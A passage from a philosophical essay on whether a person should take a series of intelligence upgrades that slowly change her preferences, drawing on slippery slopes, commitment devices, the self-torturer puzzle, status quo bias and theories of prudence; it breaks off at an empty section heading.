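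Comparing two sets of preferences directly is also difficult, because utility functions can differ in ways that don't affect choices. If Ana came to want everything twice as much, the numbers in her utility function would double, but she would make the same choices. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) remove such differences before measuring the distance between two goals. They prove that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss when an agent pursues one goal instead of the other, and that a large distance makes a large loss possible. In a test on 49,152 pairs of goals, one of their measures had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for two earlier measures.

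The distance depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its goals. If Ana's friends all worked in her laboratory, caring more about cells would hardly reduce the time she spent with them. The method also requires each goal as a complete mathematical function, and nobody can write down Ana's preferences in that form. Incomplete information may be enough for a rougher comparison. *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto, 2013) calculates distances between medical patients whose preferences are only partly known. Ana could use a distance of that kind to estimate how much she and her later self disagreed, but not how much the disagreement would matter to her. A disagreement about whether to turn up on Thursdays could matter far more to her than disagreements about dozens of composers.

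## What happens when each later self chooses again

Ana can work out today where she ought to stop, but a later Ana, with slightly different preferences, will decide whether to stop there.

### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander (2012) illustrates this problem with a story in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Somebody offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he is a pacifist and can foresee the deaths. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to a charity that saves lives. After that, he can take another pill for another $1 million as often as he likes.

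Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop, if 95 per cent of his pacifism is the lowest level at which he can trust himself to remain peaceful. But 95-per-cent Gandhi makes the decision about the sixth pill. He doesn't want to become a murderer either, but he cares slightly less about pacifism than the original did, and he thinks 90 per cent would be good enough. If each Gandhi is comfortable with a successor five points less pacifist than himself, he will keep taking five pills at a time until he becomes a murderer.

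The original Gandhi can foresee this before he takes any pills. Unless something stops him later, the first pill will lead to the hundredth, so he is deciding whether to sell all his pacifism for $100 million. One commenter on the post concludes that taking one step means deciding to go all the way. Yet refusing the first pill also seems odd to Alexander, because 99-per-cent Gandhi would have the money and behave almost exactly like the original.

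The pills weaken the preference that would have made Gandhi refuse more of them. Each Gandhi also measures the damage against his current preferences, so 95-per-cent Gandhi sees five more pills as a loss of five points, while the original would count a loss of ten.

### Slow and fast drift

Measuring afresh does no harm in the exponential model, where each upgrade removes the same proportion of the overlap and Ana's best stop was nine. When she gets there, a tenth upgrade still isn't worth taking, so the later Ana stops where the earlier one planned. In general,

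overlap after 9 + m upgrades = overlap after 9 × overlap after a further m

The earlier Ana therefore values every continuation at 0.41 times what the later Ana does, and they rank the continuations in the same order.

Now suppose that drift starts slowly. Each upgrade still adds 1 to her ability, but

overlap = 1 − n²/400

until it reaches 0 at twenty upgrades, and it stays at 0 after that. The first upgrade costs her only a quarter of a per cent of the overlap. Her best stop is eleven, which is worth 12 × (1 − 121/400) = 8.37. When she gets there, she measures the overlap from her new preferences, so m further upgrades are worth

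(12 + m) × (1 − m²/400)

and the best m is 8.

| Total upgrades | Value to Ana today | Value to Ana after eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.37 | 12.00 |
| 12 | 8.32 | 12.97 |
| 15 | 7.00 | 15.36 |
| 19 | 1.95 | 16.80 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 16.75 |

By her original preferences, nineteen upgrades are worth only 1.95, less than a quarter of the value of eleven. After nineteen she will want seven more, and after those another six. At each point, the next upgrade reduces the overlap with her current preferences by 1/400 and raises her ability by at least 1 per cent, so she finds every upgrade worth taking and ends up with all hundred. Her plan to stop at eleven changes after the first upgrade, when she would already prefer a total of twelve.

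A slow start is quite realistic. Suppose Ana divides her free time between her friends and her cells. One upgrade changes the division so little that she loses about one part in 20,000 of the time's value. With two upgrades she loses four times as much, one part in 5,000. Small departures from the best choice lose very little value, and each later Ana regards her own division as the best one, so she sees the next small shift as almost no loss.

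If drift starts fast and then slows, choosing again has the opposite effect. Suppose the overlap is 1/√(1 + n). Then n upgrades are worth √(1 + n) to Ana today, so she should take all hundred, which are worth about 10. But for each later Ana, drift starts fast again. After ten upgrades her ability is 11, and going on to a hundred would be worth only 10.6 to her, so she stops. By her original preferences, stopping there is worth 3.3, about a third of the value of taking all hundred.

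Economists know this pattern from the study of impatience. Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that a person's preferences are inconsistent over time unless she discounts delayed rewards exponentially (Ainslie, 2012, *"Eyes Open" Self Control*). Alexander gives the example of playing a computer game at midnight with work the next day. Ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, both at midnight and again at 12:10, and he is still playing at sunrise. However, Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, call preferences "effectively consistent" when a person's tastes change but she has no reason to revise her plan. Ana's preferences are effectively consistent in the exponential model, so she needs no protection from her later selves.

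### Naive, foresighted and committed choice

When drift does upset her plan, the result depends on how much of it she foresees and what she can do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with Ulysses, who has to sail past the sirens. He would most like to hear them unrestrained and then continue home. A naive Ulysses assumes he can do that, and he stays on the island for good. A "sophisticated" Ulysses foresees that he will want to stay once he hears the song, so he has the crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home.

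Unlike Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, Ana may have no way to bind her later selves. Suppose that drift starts slowly, as before, and that the clinic sells only twenty upgrades. If she is naive, and expects her later selves to follow her plan, she plans to stop at eleven but takes all twenty. If she is foresighted, she reasons backwards from the end. After nineteen upgrades she would take the twentieth. After eighteen she would know that and still go on. The same is true at every earlier stage back to the first upgrade, when stopping would be worth 2 to her later self and going on to twenty would be worth 2.05. So her choice today is between none and twenty, and she chooses none.

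| How Ana chooses | Upgrades taken | Value by her present preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Naively | 20 | 0.00 |
| With foresight but no way to commit | 0 | 1.00 |
| With a commitment to stop at eleven | 11 | 8.37 |

Foresight saves her from the worst outcome, but she also loses eleven upgrades she had good reason to want. The lawyer Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, calls the political version of this loss the "slippery slope inefficiency". People may agree that a modest law would be beneficial but still block it because they fear what it will lead to. Volokh suggests that a firm limit can therefore make small steps easier. For example, if a constitution protects the right to own guns, owners have less reason to fear that registration will end in confiscation, so they can vote for registration. Similarly, a limit Ana could rely on would let her begin the upgrades.

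Without a commitment, how well foresight works depends on details that seem irrelevant, such as the number of upgrades on sale. If the clinic sold twenty-five, Ana would know after the ninth that going any further meant going to twenty-five. That would be worth 9.36 to her then, compared with 10 for stopping, so she would stop, and today's Ana would get 7.98. The longer series protects her because the prospect of reaching its end makes her stop early enough. With a hundred on sale, the same backward reasoning would lead her to stop at nineteen, and today's Ana would get 1.95.

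Nobody could realistically do this reasoning for a hundred upgrades, because Ana would have to predict the choices of people far cleverer than she is. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers choosers who, like some chess programs, follow a decision tree only part of the way and estimate the value of the rest. Ana could look ten upgrades ahead and guess how good or bad the remainder would be. But a bad guess could lead her to the wrong choice, since moving the end of the series by five upgrades changed the answer from none to nine.

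In other circumstances foresight is enough. Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, studies a person who chooses her next self's values directly and cannot bind any later self. Translated to Ana, the central example is as follows. She cares equally about friends and cells, and could become someone who cares about only one of them. A week shared between the two is worth 0 on either outlook. A week spent entirely in the laboratory is worth 1 to someone who cares only about cells and −3 to someone who cares only about friends, so Ana, who is half of each, values it at −1. The same holds in reverse for a week spent entirely with friends. She judges the future partly by her present values, with weight λ, and partly by the values she will have then. Becoming single-minded about cells is therefore worth

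(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ

a week. If λ is below one half, this is positive, and she becomes single-minded at once and remains so. If λ is above one half, she keeps a mixed outlook for ever, although nothing prevents her or any later self from giving it up. With λ near 0 she resembles the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, and with λ near 1 the realistic one.

This stability is fragile. Liu proves that if one outlook valued the shared week even slightly more than the other did, any equilibrium would eventually lead to a single-minded outlook, though the person might keep sharing her weeks for a very long time first. The model also leaves out the gain in ability that tempts Ana at the clinic.

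### Commitment devices and Schelling fences

A commitment device is an arrangement made now that stops one's later self from choosing otherwise. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) collects everyday examples. People put the alarm clock on the far side of the room, have a friend ration their cigarettes, or accept lower interest on a Christmas savings account because the bank makes the money harder to withdraw. In one company dining room, staff had to order lunch by telephone at 9:30, soon after breakfast, when food tempted them least. The economist Yves Le Yaouanq distinguishes foresighted people from naive ones by their willingness to make such commitments, since naive people underestimate how often they will deviate from their plans.

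In Alexander's story, Gandhi can swear an oath to take only five pills, or he can give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The oath works only if he still cares about oaths after five pills. He probably will, because the pills affect only his reluctance to murder. Ana has less reason for confidence, since the upgrades might also change how much she cares about keeping her word. Some decision theorists recommend "resolute" choice, which means sticking to the plan that seemed best at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a person can choose against what she prefers, all things considered, at the time. If Ana keeps to her plan because she values honouring commitments, that value is one of her preferences and must also survive the upgrades.

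Alexander calls the limit a Schelling fence. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out, and a Schelling fence is one that a person or group commits to defending. His computer-game player chooses midnight because it is a round number. At midnight, the player can compare stopping with abandoning the only limit he is likely to respect, which probably means playing all night. If he compared midnight only with 12:10, he would choose 12:10.

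The same comparison could keep Ana from going past eleven upgrades. With a hundred upgrades available, stopping at eleven is worth 12 to the Ana who gets there, and stopping at nineteen would be worth 16.8. But if she expects that going past eleven would lead her to take all hundred, which is worth 0 to her, she has a strong reason of her own to stop. She loses that reason if she trusts some later Ana to stop at nineteen.

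Clear limits are easier to defend than vague ones. Schelling thought that a ban on cigarettes was easier to enforce than a flexible ration. He once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal, which led to tortured reasoning on Thanksgiving afternoon and to token sandwiches on the way home from skiing so that he could smoke. Ana's clearest limit would be no upgrades, but that would leave her with 1 instead of 8.37. A limit of eleven is also clear, as long as the clinic doesn't offer "maintenance visits" that also improve her memory.

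One of Schelling's better devices would be of little use to Ana. He imagines a smoker who may smoke whenever he likes, provided he gives three hours' notice. The smoker usually recovers his resolve and withdraws the notice before the time is up. This works because the craving passes and he wants to quit again. Ana's earlier preferences won't return by themselves, so she would still want the twelfth upgrade even three months later.

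### Whether a cleverer self would escape

Even ordinary people are good at escaping their own arrangements. Schelling observed that the part of a person that gives in to temptation often seems as ingenious as the part that resists it. He also pointed out that deceit, which people often use to manage one another, is nearly useless for managing oneself, because it is hard to hide something and then forget where it is. Ana's position is worse because, in the model, eleven upgrades would make her twelve times as able as she was when she designed the lock. Omohundro's self-improving program could escape in a similar way, through its proxy agent.

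An unreliable lock can still be worth having. Suppose that the clinic sells twenty upgrades and that Ana will take them all if the lock fails, which is worth 0 to her today. Stopping at eleven is then worth 8.37 times the chance that the lock holds, and this is better than refusing every upgrade if the chance is above about 12 per cent. But the chance probably falls as she becomes cleverer. If each upgrade reduces it by five percentage points from an initial 100, the value is

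(1 + n) × (1 − n²/400) × (1 − 0.05n)

and her best stop is seven, worth 4.56. At eleven she would be more capable, but the lock would have only a 45 per cent chance of holding, and her prospects would be worth 3.77. The possibility of escape is thus a reason to stop earlier, even if her preferences drift no faster.

She would do best with a device that greater intelligence doesn't help to defeat, such as having the clinic destroy the only equipment that fits her implant. Ordinary contracts are weaker because, as Schelling (1982) explains in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the law doesn't enforce a promise to oneself, and the person who receives a promise can always release the one who made it. A customer at an American weight-loss resort couldn't legally bind the management to keep him there once he asked to leave. Schelling considered contracts without such a release, but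 somebody would still need an interest in enforcing them. The clinic is a poor choice because it wants to sell more upgrades. The quartet has a better motive, but its members would have to hold out against a friend who could argue much better than they could.

### Whether the earlier self may bind the later one

A lock that works raises a different objection, because the Ana it restrains may have as good a claim to decide as the Ana who installed it. Most onlookers side with the smoker who wants to quit, but Schelling came to doubt that such easy cases settle much. He noticed that he wrote about getting out of bed only when he was awake, so the self that preferred to stay in bed had no say. When two selves disagree, he wrote, "Both selves can be authentic", and the question may be how to treat them fairly rather than which one is real. Ana is in the same position when she sets her limit,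 because no later Ana is there to object. A smoker may thank his friends the next morning for hiding the cigarettes, but the Ana whom the lock restrains may never be grateful for it.

The later Ana may also know something that the earlier one did not. Schelling imagines someone who has arranged to pay a penalty if he ever smokes again, and then learns that he is dying anyway or that tobacco won't harm him. After eleven upgrades, Ana might discover that a twelfth would change her preferences far less than the clinic had predicted. A sensible arrangement would release her in that case. But a cleverer Ana could argue that any exception applies to her, and an arrangement that no argument can undo would bind her even when she is right.

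Economists usually judge commitments by what the first self wants, and critics call this unfair to the later ones. In *Commitment and Welfare*, Caliendo and Findley (2014) compare that standard with a Pareto criterion, under which a change is an improvement only if some self gains and none loses. They find that the two standards agree if there are enough selves, sometimes as few as three. The two standards can also agree at the clinic. If the only alternative to stopping at eleven upgrades is to go on to a hundred, every Ana from today's to the one at eleven prefers to stop at eleven, and the later Anas who would have disagreed never exist. If the clinic sells only twenty upgrades, the standards disagree. The Ana at eleven values twenty at 16.75 and eleven at 12, so the lock benefits today's Ana but harms her successor.

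## Whether the cutoff can be arbitrary

Suppose Ana finds a lock she can trust and sets it at forty upgrades. Her sister calls the number arbitrary, which could mean that forty is no better than forty-one, that stopping around forty is no better than stopping around ten or ninety, or that Ana chose forty only because it is a round number.

Ana can accept that her exact cutoff is arbitrary and still deny that its general region is. Suppose that, by her present preferences, twenty-five upgrades would help too little with her research, and after fifty-five she would miss too many Thursdays. Between those points, one upgrade more or less makes almost no difference, just as numbers next to the best one were worth nearly as much in the earlier models. Ana then has no reason to prefer forty to forty-one, but she has a strong reason to prefer forty to ninety, because fifty small losses add up to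 a large one. Similarly, a town that sets a limit of 30 miles an hour on its high street can easily show that 70 would be more dangerous, even if it can't show that 31 would be noticeably so.

If Ana weighed her friends against her research to find a range of acceptable cutoffs, and then picked forty upgrades from that range because forty was easy to remember, she did nothing wrong. A conspicuous number is also easier to stick to, as with Schelling fences. But if she took all hundred upgrades because a hundred is a round number, she chose by roundness when she should have chosen by her preferences.

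### The self-torturer

Her sister could still object that once Ana reaches forty, she will have no reason to stop there. The forty-first upgrade will offer a clear benefit with almost no downside, and so will the forty-second. Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) presents the best-known version of this problem.

Quinn imagines a man, the self-torturer, who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one to the next that he can't feel the difference. At the start of each week he may try out and compare different settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He may then leave it alone or advance it by one setting. He gets $10,000 for each advance, but he can never turn the dial back.

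Each week he seems to have a good reason to advance, since he will be $10,000 richer and feel no worse. If he advances every week, after about nineteen years he will have $10 million and be in such pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0. So he prefers every setting to the one before it, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. No utility function can represent these preferences, because utility would have to rise with every setting up to 1,000 and yet be lower at 1,000 than at 0.

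Quinn's own solution was that the self-torturer should decide in advance on a reasonable place to stop and keep to it, although he will want to go one setting further when he gets there. He can find a reasonable place by comparing only settings far enough apart to feel different. Ana could do the same with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 upgrades, and find that 40 is best. If she compared 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 instead, she might settle on 50. Both series lead her to the same region, and only the exact number depends on which one she uses.

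The usual theory of instrumental rationality doesn't support a plan to stop at setting 25, because the self-torturer gives up $10,000 that he would prefer to have, all things considered. The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that someone who abandons the plan can expect to slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that a rational person needn't expect to slide. He could stop at 26, where he would be richer and couldn't tell the pain from the pain at 25. It is hard to see what would be irrational about that. They make the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests picking a number at random from a roughly bounded safe range.

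Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy think the self-torturer has overlooked some evidence. Suppose he describes his pain many times at each setting. He calls it "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time at one setting and 96 per cent of the time at the next, and "moderately painful" the rest of the time. He then has reason to think that the second setting hurts slightly more, and he should stop when the extra pain is no longer worth the money. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that neighbouring settings can't all be alike in every comparison, because setting 0 would then feel the same as setting 1,000. But they doubt that better information solves the problem, since a similar problem arises where there are no hidden differences to find.

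Their example is a smoker for whom every cigarette brings the same pleasure and the same tiny, independent chance of cancer. Every choice is identical, so if she weighs the pleasure against the risk each time, she must either smoke every cigarette or never start. Yet it seems reasonable to smoke a few and then quit. A defender of the usual theory could insist that if one cigarette is worth its risk, so is the next, but by the same reasoning nobody could reasonably break the speed limit once, to get to a meeting, without being willing to do it every time.

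Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution starts from what they call vague projects, which have no exact point of completion. A writer who goes back to her desk could have read one more newspaper article and still finished her book, but if she reasoned like that every time, she would never finish. To be rational, she must work often enough to finish, and she may rationally work even when she would rather read. The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. He may stop at any setting that lets him do acceptably well at both, and no setting is best. If he could advance only once, he should take the money, because a single advance wouldn't threaten either project.

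A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), objects that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. Less pain is always better, so people don't aim for a vague level of comfort and stop caring once they reach it. If that is right, the self-torturer can add up his gains and losses. The thousand advances together leave him worse off, so at least one of them must do so, whether or not he can tell which. The debate isn't settled. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers three approaches to such cases, the first of which depends on when it is rational to revise an earlier intention.

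### Heaps, cairns and radical enhancement

If at least one advance is a bad bargain, it is odd that nobody can say which. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson (2016) traces the difficulty to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But anyone who applies that principle 9,995 times has to conclude that five grains make a heap, which is false.

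Most philosophers reject the principle, though it looks plausible. Some think there is an exact point at which the heap ends but we don't know where it is. Others think the way people use the word "heap" has never settled where that point is. On either view, ten thousand grains are a heap and five are not, even though we can't say exactly where the heap ends. The same reasoning applies to Ana's affection. If no single upgrade could end her love for her friends, as seems plausible, she would still love them after a hundred upgrades, but the clinic expects her to have no concern for them left by then.

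Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer's problem is a sorites, because he has to decide at each step whether a little more pain is worth the money, not find the last bearable pain. Elson replies that this comparison can itself be vague. In his illustration, each advance adds 5 to the value of the money and increases the pain by about a third. The self-torturer does best at setting 10, and by setting 16 he is worse off than at the start. Real preferences are less exact, so instead of a single best setting there is a zone where it is unsettled or unknowable whether another advance is worthwhile. Elson thinks he should pick any setting in this zone, since none is clearly better than another and he could clearly do better than any setting outside it. Tenenbaum and Raffman's practical advice is largely the same. Elson admits, though, that a version with truly imperceptible differences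 is a problem for any view.

Elson also distinguishes desires that a person either satisfies or doesn't from desires for more or less of something. A shepherd who wants a cairn, a pile of stones to mark the way, either has one by nightfall or doesn't. If he needs fifteen stones, each takes half an hour to move, and he has only six hours left, he may as well not start. The self-torturer always wants less pain, so he has a reason to stop even after he has gone too far. If Ana only wants to keep her friendships, she is like the shepherd. Once they were over, that desire would give her no reason to refuse further upgrades. If she instead wants to care about her friends as much as she can, her present preferences give her a reason to stop however many upgrades she has had.

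The term "radical enhancement" is vague in the same way, since nobody can say how many moderate enhancements add up to a radical one. Brennan answers that there are clear cases, such as telepathy or a life of a thousand years, and that people can recognise them without knowing where the category begins. An enhancement is probably radical if it does one or more of the following:

- It gives someone an ability that no unenhanced human could have.
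- It changes her moral status, or probably would.
- It greatly changes how vulnerable she is, physically or mentally.
- It leaves her and unenhanced people unable to relate to one another.

The only condition Brennan considers necessary for a radical enhancement is that it gives someone an otherwise impossible ability, and even that isn't sufficient. Nobody can jump ten feet straight up (the record is 5.4 feet), but a drug that let people do so wouldn't seem radical.

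These signs don't remove the vagueness, because people can relate to one another more or less well, but they could help Ana find her region. She would probably learn more by asking whether she and the cellist could still enjoy a conversation than by counting upgrades.

### A standard that moves

Ana resembles the self-torturer. Each step is small and attractive, she may be unable to go back, and the end may be worse than the beginning by her present preferences. But he judges by the same standard throughout. At setting 1,000 he minds pain as much as he did at the start and wants his old life back, whereas Ana will be content after a hundred upgrades.

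Bratman's argument for keeping to a plan is weaker in Ana's case, because it depends on the self-torturer expecting to regret going on, and she has no reason to expect regret.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's account also suits Ana less well than it suits the self-torturer. They think a person needs no plan because he can stop when he has gone far enough, as someone browsing the web stops in time to finish a memo. The self-torturer can do this because "far enough" means the same to him at every setting. Ana will decide at forty by what she wants then, and the range that counted as far enough may have shifted from twenty-five to fifty-five when she started to sixty to ninety by that time. She therefore needs to fix a number in advance more than he does, even if the exact number is arbitrary.

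At any one time, Ana's preferences can be consistent, while his are circular. Today she can rank all the stopping points consistently, with those around forty at the top, and each later Ana can do the same with a different favourite. The series can therefore end badly for today's Ana even if no Ana ever has inconsistent preferences.

### Picking a number

Ana has to fix a number without a reason to prefer it to the numbers near it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in *Picking and Choosing* (1977), and distinguished it from choosing, which people do on the basis of a preference. A shopper picks when she takes one of several identical cans of soup. She has a reason to take a can, because she would rather have any of them than none, but she has no reason to take that one over the others. If she insisted on such a reason, she would end up with no soup. Ana likewise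 has a reason to set a limit somewhere between twenty-five and fifty-five, and she can pick forty.

Her situation differs slightly from the shopper's. The shopper would take whichever can was a penny cheaper, but a penny off the price of fifty upgrades probably wouldn't bring Ana any closer to deciding between fifty and thirty. Thirty would leave her closer to her friends and fifty would do more for her research, and she can't compare those benefits precisely enough for a penny to matter. So she isn't exactly indifferent, but picking still seems reasonable because she has no better way to decide.

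Picking again every few months would be a mistake. Suppose she reached forty and moved her limit to forty-five because forty-five seemed no worse, and then to fifty for the same reason. She could leave the region without moving to a number that seemed worse than the last. She avoids this by picking once and then acting on it. Once she has told the quartet and set the lock, she also has a new reason to stop at forty, because her friends will be relying on it.

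### A cutoff at the present

The most conspicuous limit is zero, which would leave Ana with the mind she has now. Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) gives a reason to be suspicious of it. When someone thinks raising some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they must believe the present level is better than the levels on either side, and they need to explain why. Most quantities are at their best at only a few of their possible values, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them. If they can't explain it, they probably have a status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one.

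There is a good deal of evidence for this bias. In a study that Bostrom and Ord cite, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who had reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their own service.

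Few people would choose to become slightly less intelligent. Someone who also refuses to become slightly more intelligent therefore needs to explain why they should stay at their current level. Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds of explanation in principle. Evolution may have brought a quantity close to its best value, as it probably has with the size of the human heart. The burden of changing may outweigh the benefit, which could be why the United States should keep its old units of measurement. The possible losses may be larger than the possible gains, or the change may replace the person it is supposed to benefit. They don't think any of these justifies a general opposition to greater intelligence, though they find the possibility of replacing the person more troubling when the enhancement is very large.

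Bostrom and Ord are mainly concerned with whether enhancement would be good for society, but they say that individuals can also apply the test to prudential decisions, where it may be easier to pass. In another experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90 per cent declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may simply have grown attached to what they had, which needn't be irrational. Such an attachment can't settle what would be best for everyone, but prudence is about what is good for Ana, which depends partly on what she is attached to.

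The test is also less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. It is therefore a stronger argument against refusing the first upgrade than against stopping before the hundredth.

### Valuing one's actual preferences as an explanation

Ana could explain a cutoff at zero by saying that she values the preferences she has. If any change in her intelligence, up or down, would alter them, her present level is special because staying there preserves them best.

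It doesn't follow that she should refuse the first upgrade. Suppose an upgrade raises her ability by 1 per cent, a downgrade lowers it by 1 per cent, and both reduce the overlap by the same amount. As before, the value of each future is her ability times the overlap.

| Overlap lost by a step in either direction | One downgrade | No change | One upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 per cent | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.007 |
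| 2 per cent | 0.970 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

If small changes in her preferences are only a very small loss to her, she should take the upgrade. Her present level of ability is best only if, even with a small upgrade, she would lose more from the reduced overlap between her new and current preferences than she would gain from the added ability. So valuing her actual preferences can be the kind of explanation Bostrom and Ord ask for, but whether it succeeds depends on how much each upgrade would change her.

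Bostrom and Ord's second test could help her find out whether this is her real reason. They imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and dulls everyone's mind, and that people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the effect. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were before the accident. Hardly anyone would want to add more of the chemical to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there would be a strong case for the treatment even if the accident had never happened.

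Suppose Ana's mind is about to improve in this way, and her concern for her friends will fall as it would after an upgrade. If she would keep taking the chemical to prevent the improvement, her refusal of the upgrade probably rests on her preferences. If she would let the improvement happen, she may have refused the upgrade only because she was reluctant to interfere with things as they were.

### Nebel's defence of the status quo

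Ana's sister might object that this only shifts the arbitrariness to Ana's preferences. If Ana had met different friends or studied law, she would now be defending different preferences just as firmly. Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that favouring the status quo is nevertheless sometimes fully rational.

Nebel begins with subjective theories, according to which a person's reasons for a preference can come only from her other preferences. Defenders of these theories can criticise a preference that wouldn't survive full information and clear thinking. But people often favour the status quo even when they know just as much about the alternatives, so better information wouldn't always change their minds.

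It is also hard for a subjectivist to call the bias arbitrary. If "arbitrary" means that nothing about the option itself counts in its favour, subjectivists already deny that there are reasons of that kind. They could instead mean that the preference draws an unnatural distinction. But the distinction between what exists now and what doesn't is no more unnatural than the one between oneself and other people, and it seems perfectly rational to prefer an outcome because it is better for oneself.

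An accidental origin doesn't settle the matter either. Nebel supposes that the British first chose to drive on the left for no particular reason. That alone doesn't show whether they have a good reason to do so today. Similarly, Ana may have joined the quartet only because she missed a train, and still have good reason to want to stay.

Nebel then considers objective theories, which allow features of the outcomes themselves to provide reasons, and applies Cohen's principle of keeping what already has value. If Cohen is right, both more and less intelligence could be worse than the present level, because either change might damage something of existing value. Nebel calls this a "merely partial rescue", since the reasons to become more intelligent may still be stronger.

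The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's principle is just status quo bias stated as a theory. People with that bias would find the principle attractive whether or not it was true, so its appeal is weak evidence for it. In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen (2023) defends the bias itself, arguing that such inborn inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. But Bostrom and Ord point out that a sweet tooth, which was adaptive when high-calorie food was scarce, is now harmful.

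In Nebel's best example, from the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children. Job still has reason to regret the loss, however good the new children are, and that reason depends little on a habit of keeping things as they are. Ana could likewise say she has reason to regret losing her friends, even if the clinic promised her better ones.

Even so, Cohen's principle doesn't single out zero upgrades as her cutoff. If the first upgrade would help her research a lot and barely affect her friendships, her reason to preserve them is too weak to rule it out. By the fortieth, another upgrade would add less to her research and she would lose more Thursdays with her friends, so the same reason might be strong enough to rule it out.

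## Which preferences prudence counts

Ana picked forty upgrades from a range based on what she wants today, and a later Ana would set a different range. So she can use prudence to choose her cutoff only if she first decides whether her current or later preferences determine what is good for her.

How many upgrades are best for Ana depends on which of her preferences count. In the exponential model, each upgrade adds 1 to her ability and removes about a tenth of the remaining overlap with her present preferences. Judged by those present preferences, n upgrades are worth (1 + n) × e^(−0.1n), which is highest at nine upgrades. After n upgrades, Ana's choices fully serve her new preferences. Judged by those, the upgrades are worth 1 + n, so more are always better. Several theories of prudence combine these two values in different ways.

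### Present preferences only

The simplest theory counts only what Ana wants now. MacIntosh (1993) defends it as an account of practical rationality in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*. He takes preferring something to mean being disposed to choose whatever makes it more likely. A person who gives up what she prefers now for a preference she doesn't yet have is therefore reasoning badly about means and ends, unless she also cares now about satisfying the later preference. MacIntosh rejects the rival view that rational people pursue only what they will still want when they get it. On that view, it would be irrational to buy life insurance for your family's sake, because you will be dead and want nothing when it pays out.

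On this theory, Ana should stop at nine upgrades. The later Ana's delight with a hundred is no reason to go on, because today's Ana doesn't want that delight.

MacIntosh also considers a man who wants to spend all his money on films, although at fifty he will wish he had bought a house. Most people would call him imprudent, yet he is doing nothing wrong by his present preferences. MacIntosh replies that if the man had to act on both his present and future preferences, he would have to prefer films to a house and a house to films, and nobody can act consistently on that. This reply seems too quick, because the man could weight each preference and add them up to get a single consistent ranking. MacIntosh also asks why the man should care now about getting a house he doesn't want, and that question is harder to answer.

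### A whole life, counted equally

Bricker's answer is that prudence concerns a person's life as a whole, so no moment in it has special authority. One of his examples is a man who has worked all his life on a masterpiece that would make him famous after his death. On his last day he stops caring about fame and would rather not send the manuscript to a publisher. For decades he wanted it published whatever he might come to think later, and Bricker holds that this earlier preference still counts. Bricker's measure is

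value of a life = average, over every moment in it, of how much the person values that life at that moment

He averages because adding up sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a man with incurable cancer has always thought that a final year of decline would be worthless. He will live for fifty-one years if he goes through it and fifty if he doesn't, and in every year of either life he values the longer life at 100 and the shorter one at 101. The totals are 51 × 100 = 5,100 and 50 × 101 = 5,050, so adding up favours the longer life, even though he always preferred the shorter one. The averages are 100 and 101, so averaging favours the life he preferred. Likewise, if the upgrades also lengthened Ana's life, averaging would not favour them merely because they gave her more years.

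Suppose Ana is forty and will live to eighty, and treat the hundred months of upgrades as a single moment. Half the moments of her life then belong to Anas with her present preferences, and half to the upgraded Ana:

value = 0.5 × (1 + n) × e^(−0.1n) + 0.5 × (1 + n)

This rises with every upgrade, so she should take all hundred. Stopping early is best only if the upgraded Ana has less than about 4.3 per cent of the life. If Ana were already eighty, with three years to live, the figure would be 3.6 per cent, and she should stop at ten. Yet a long past seems a poor reason for her to be more cautious if she wants exactly what the younger Ana wants. Bricker also describes a "future-directed" prudence that ignores past preferences, under which both the younger and the older Ana should take all hundred.

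### Weighting the selves

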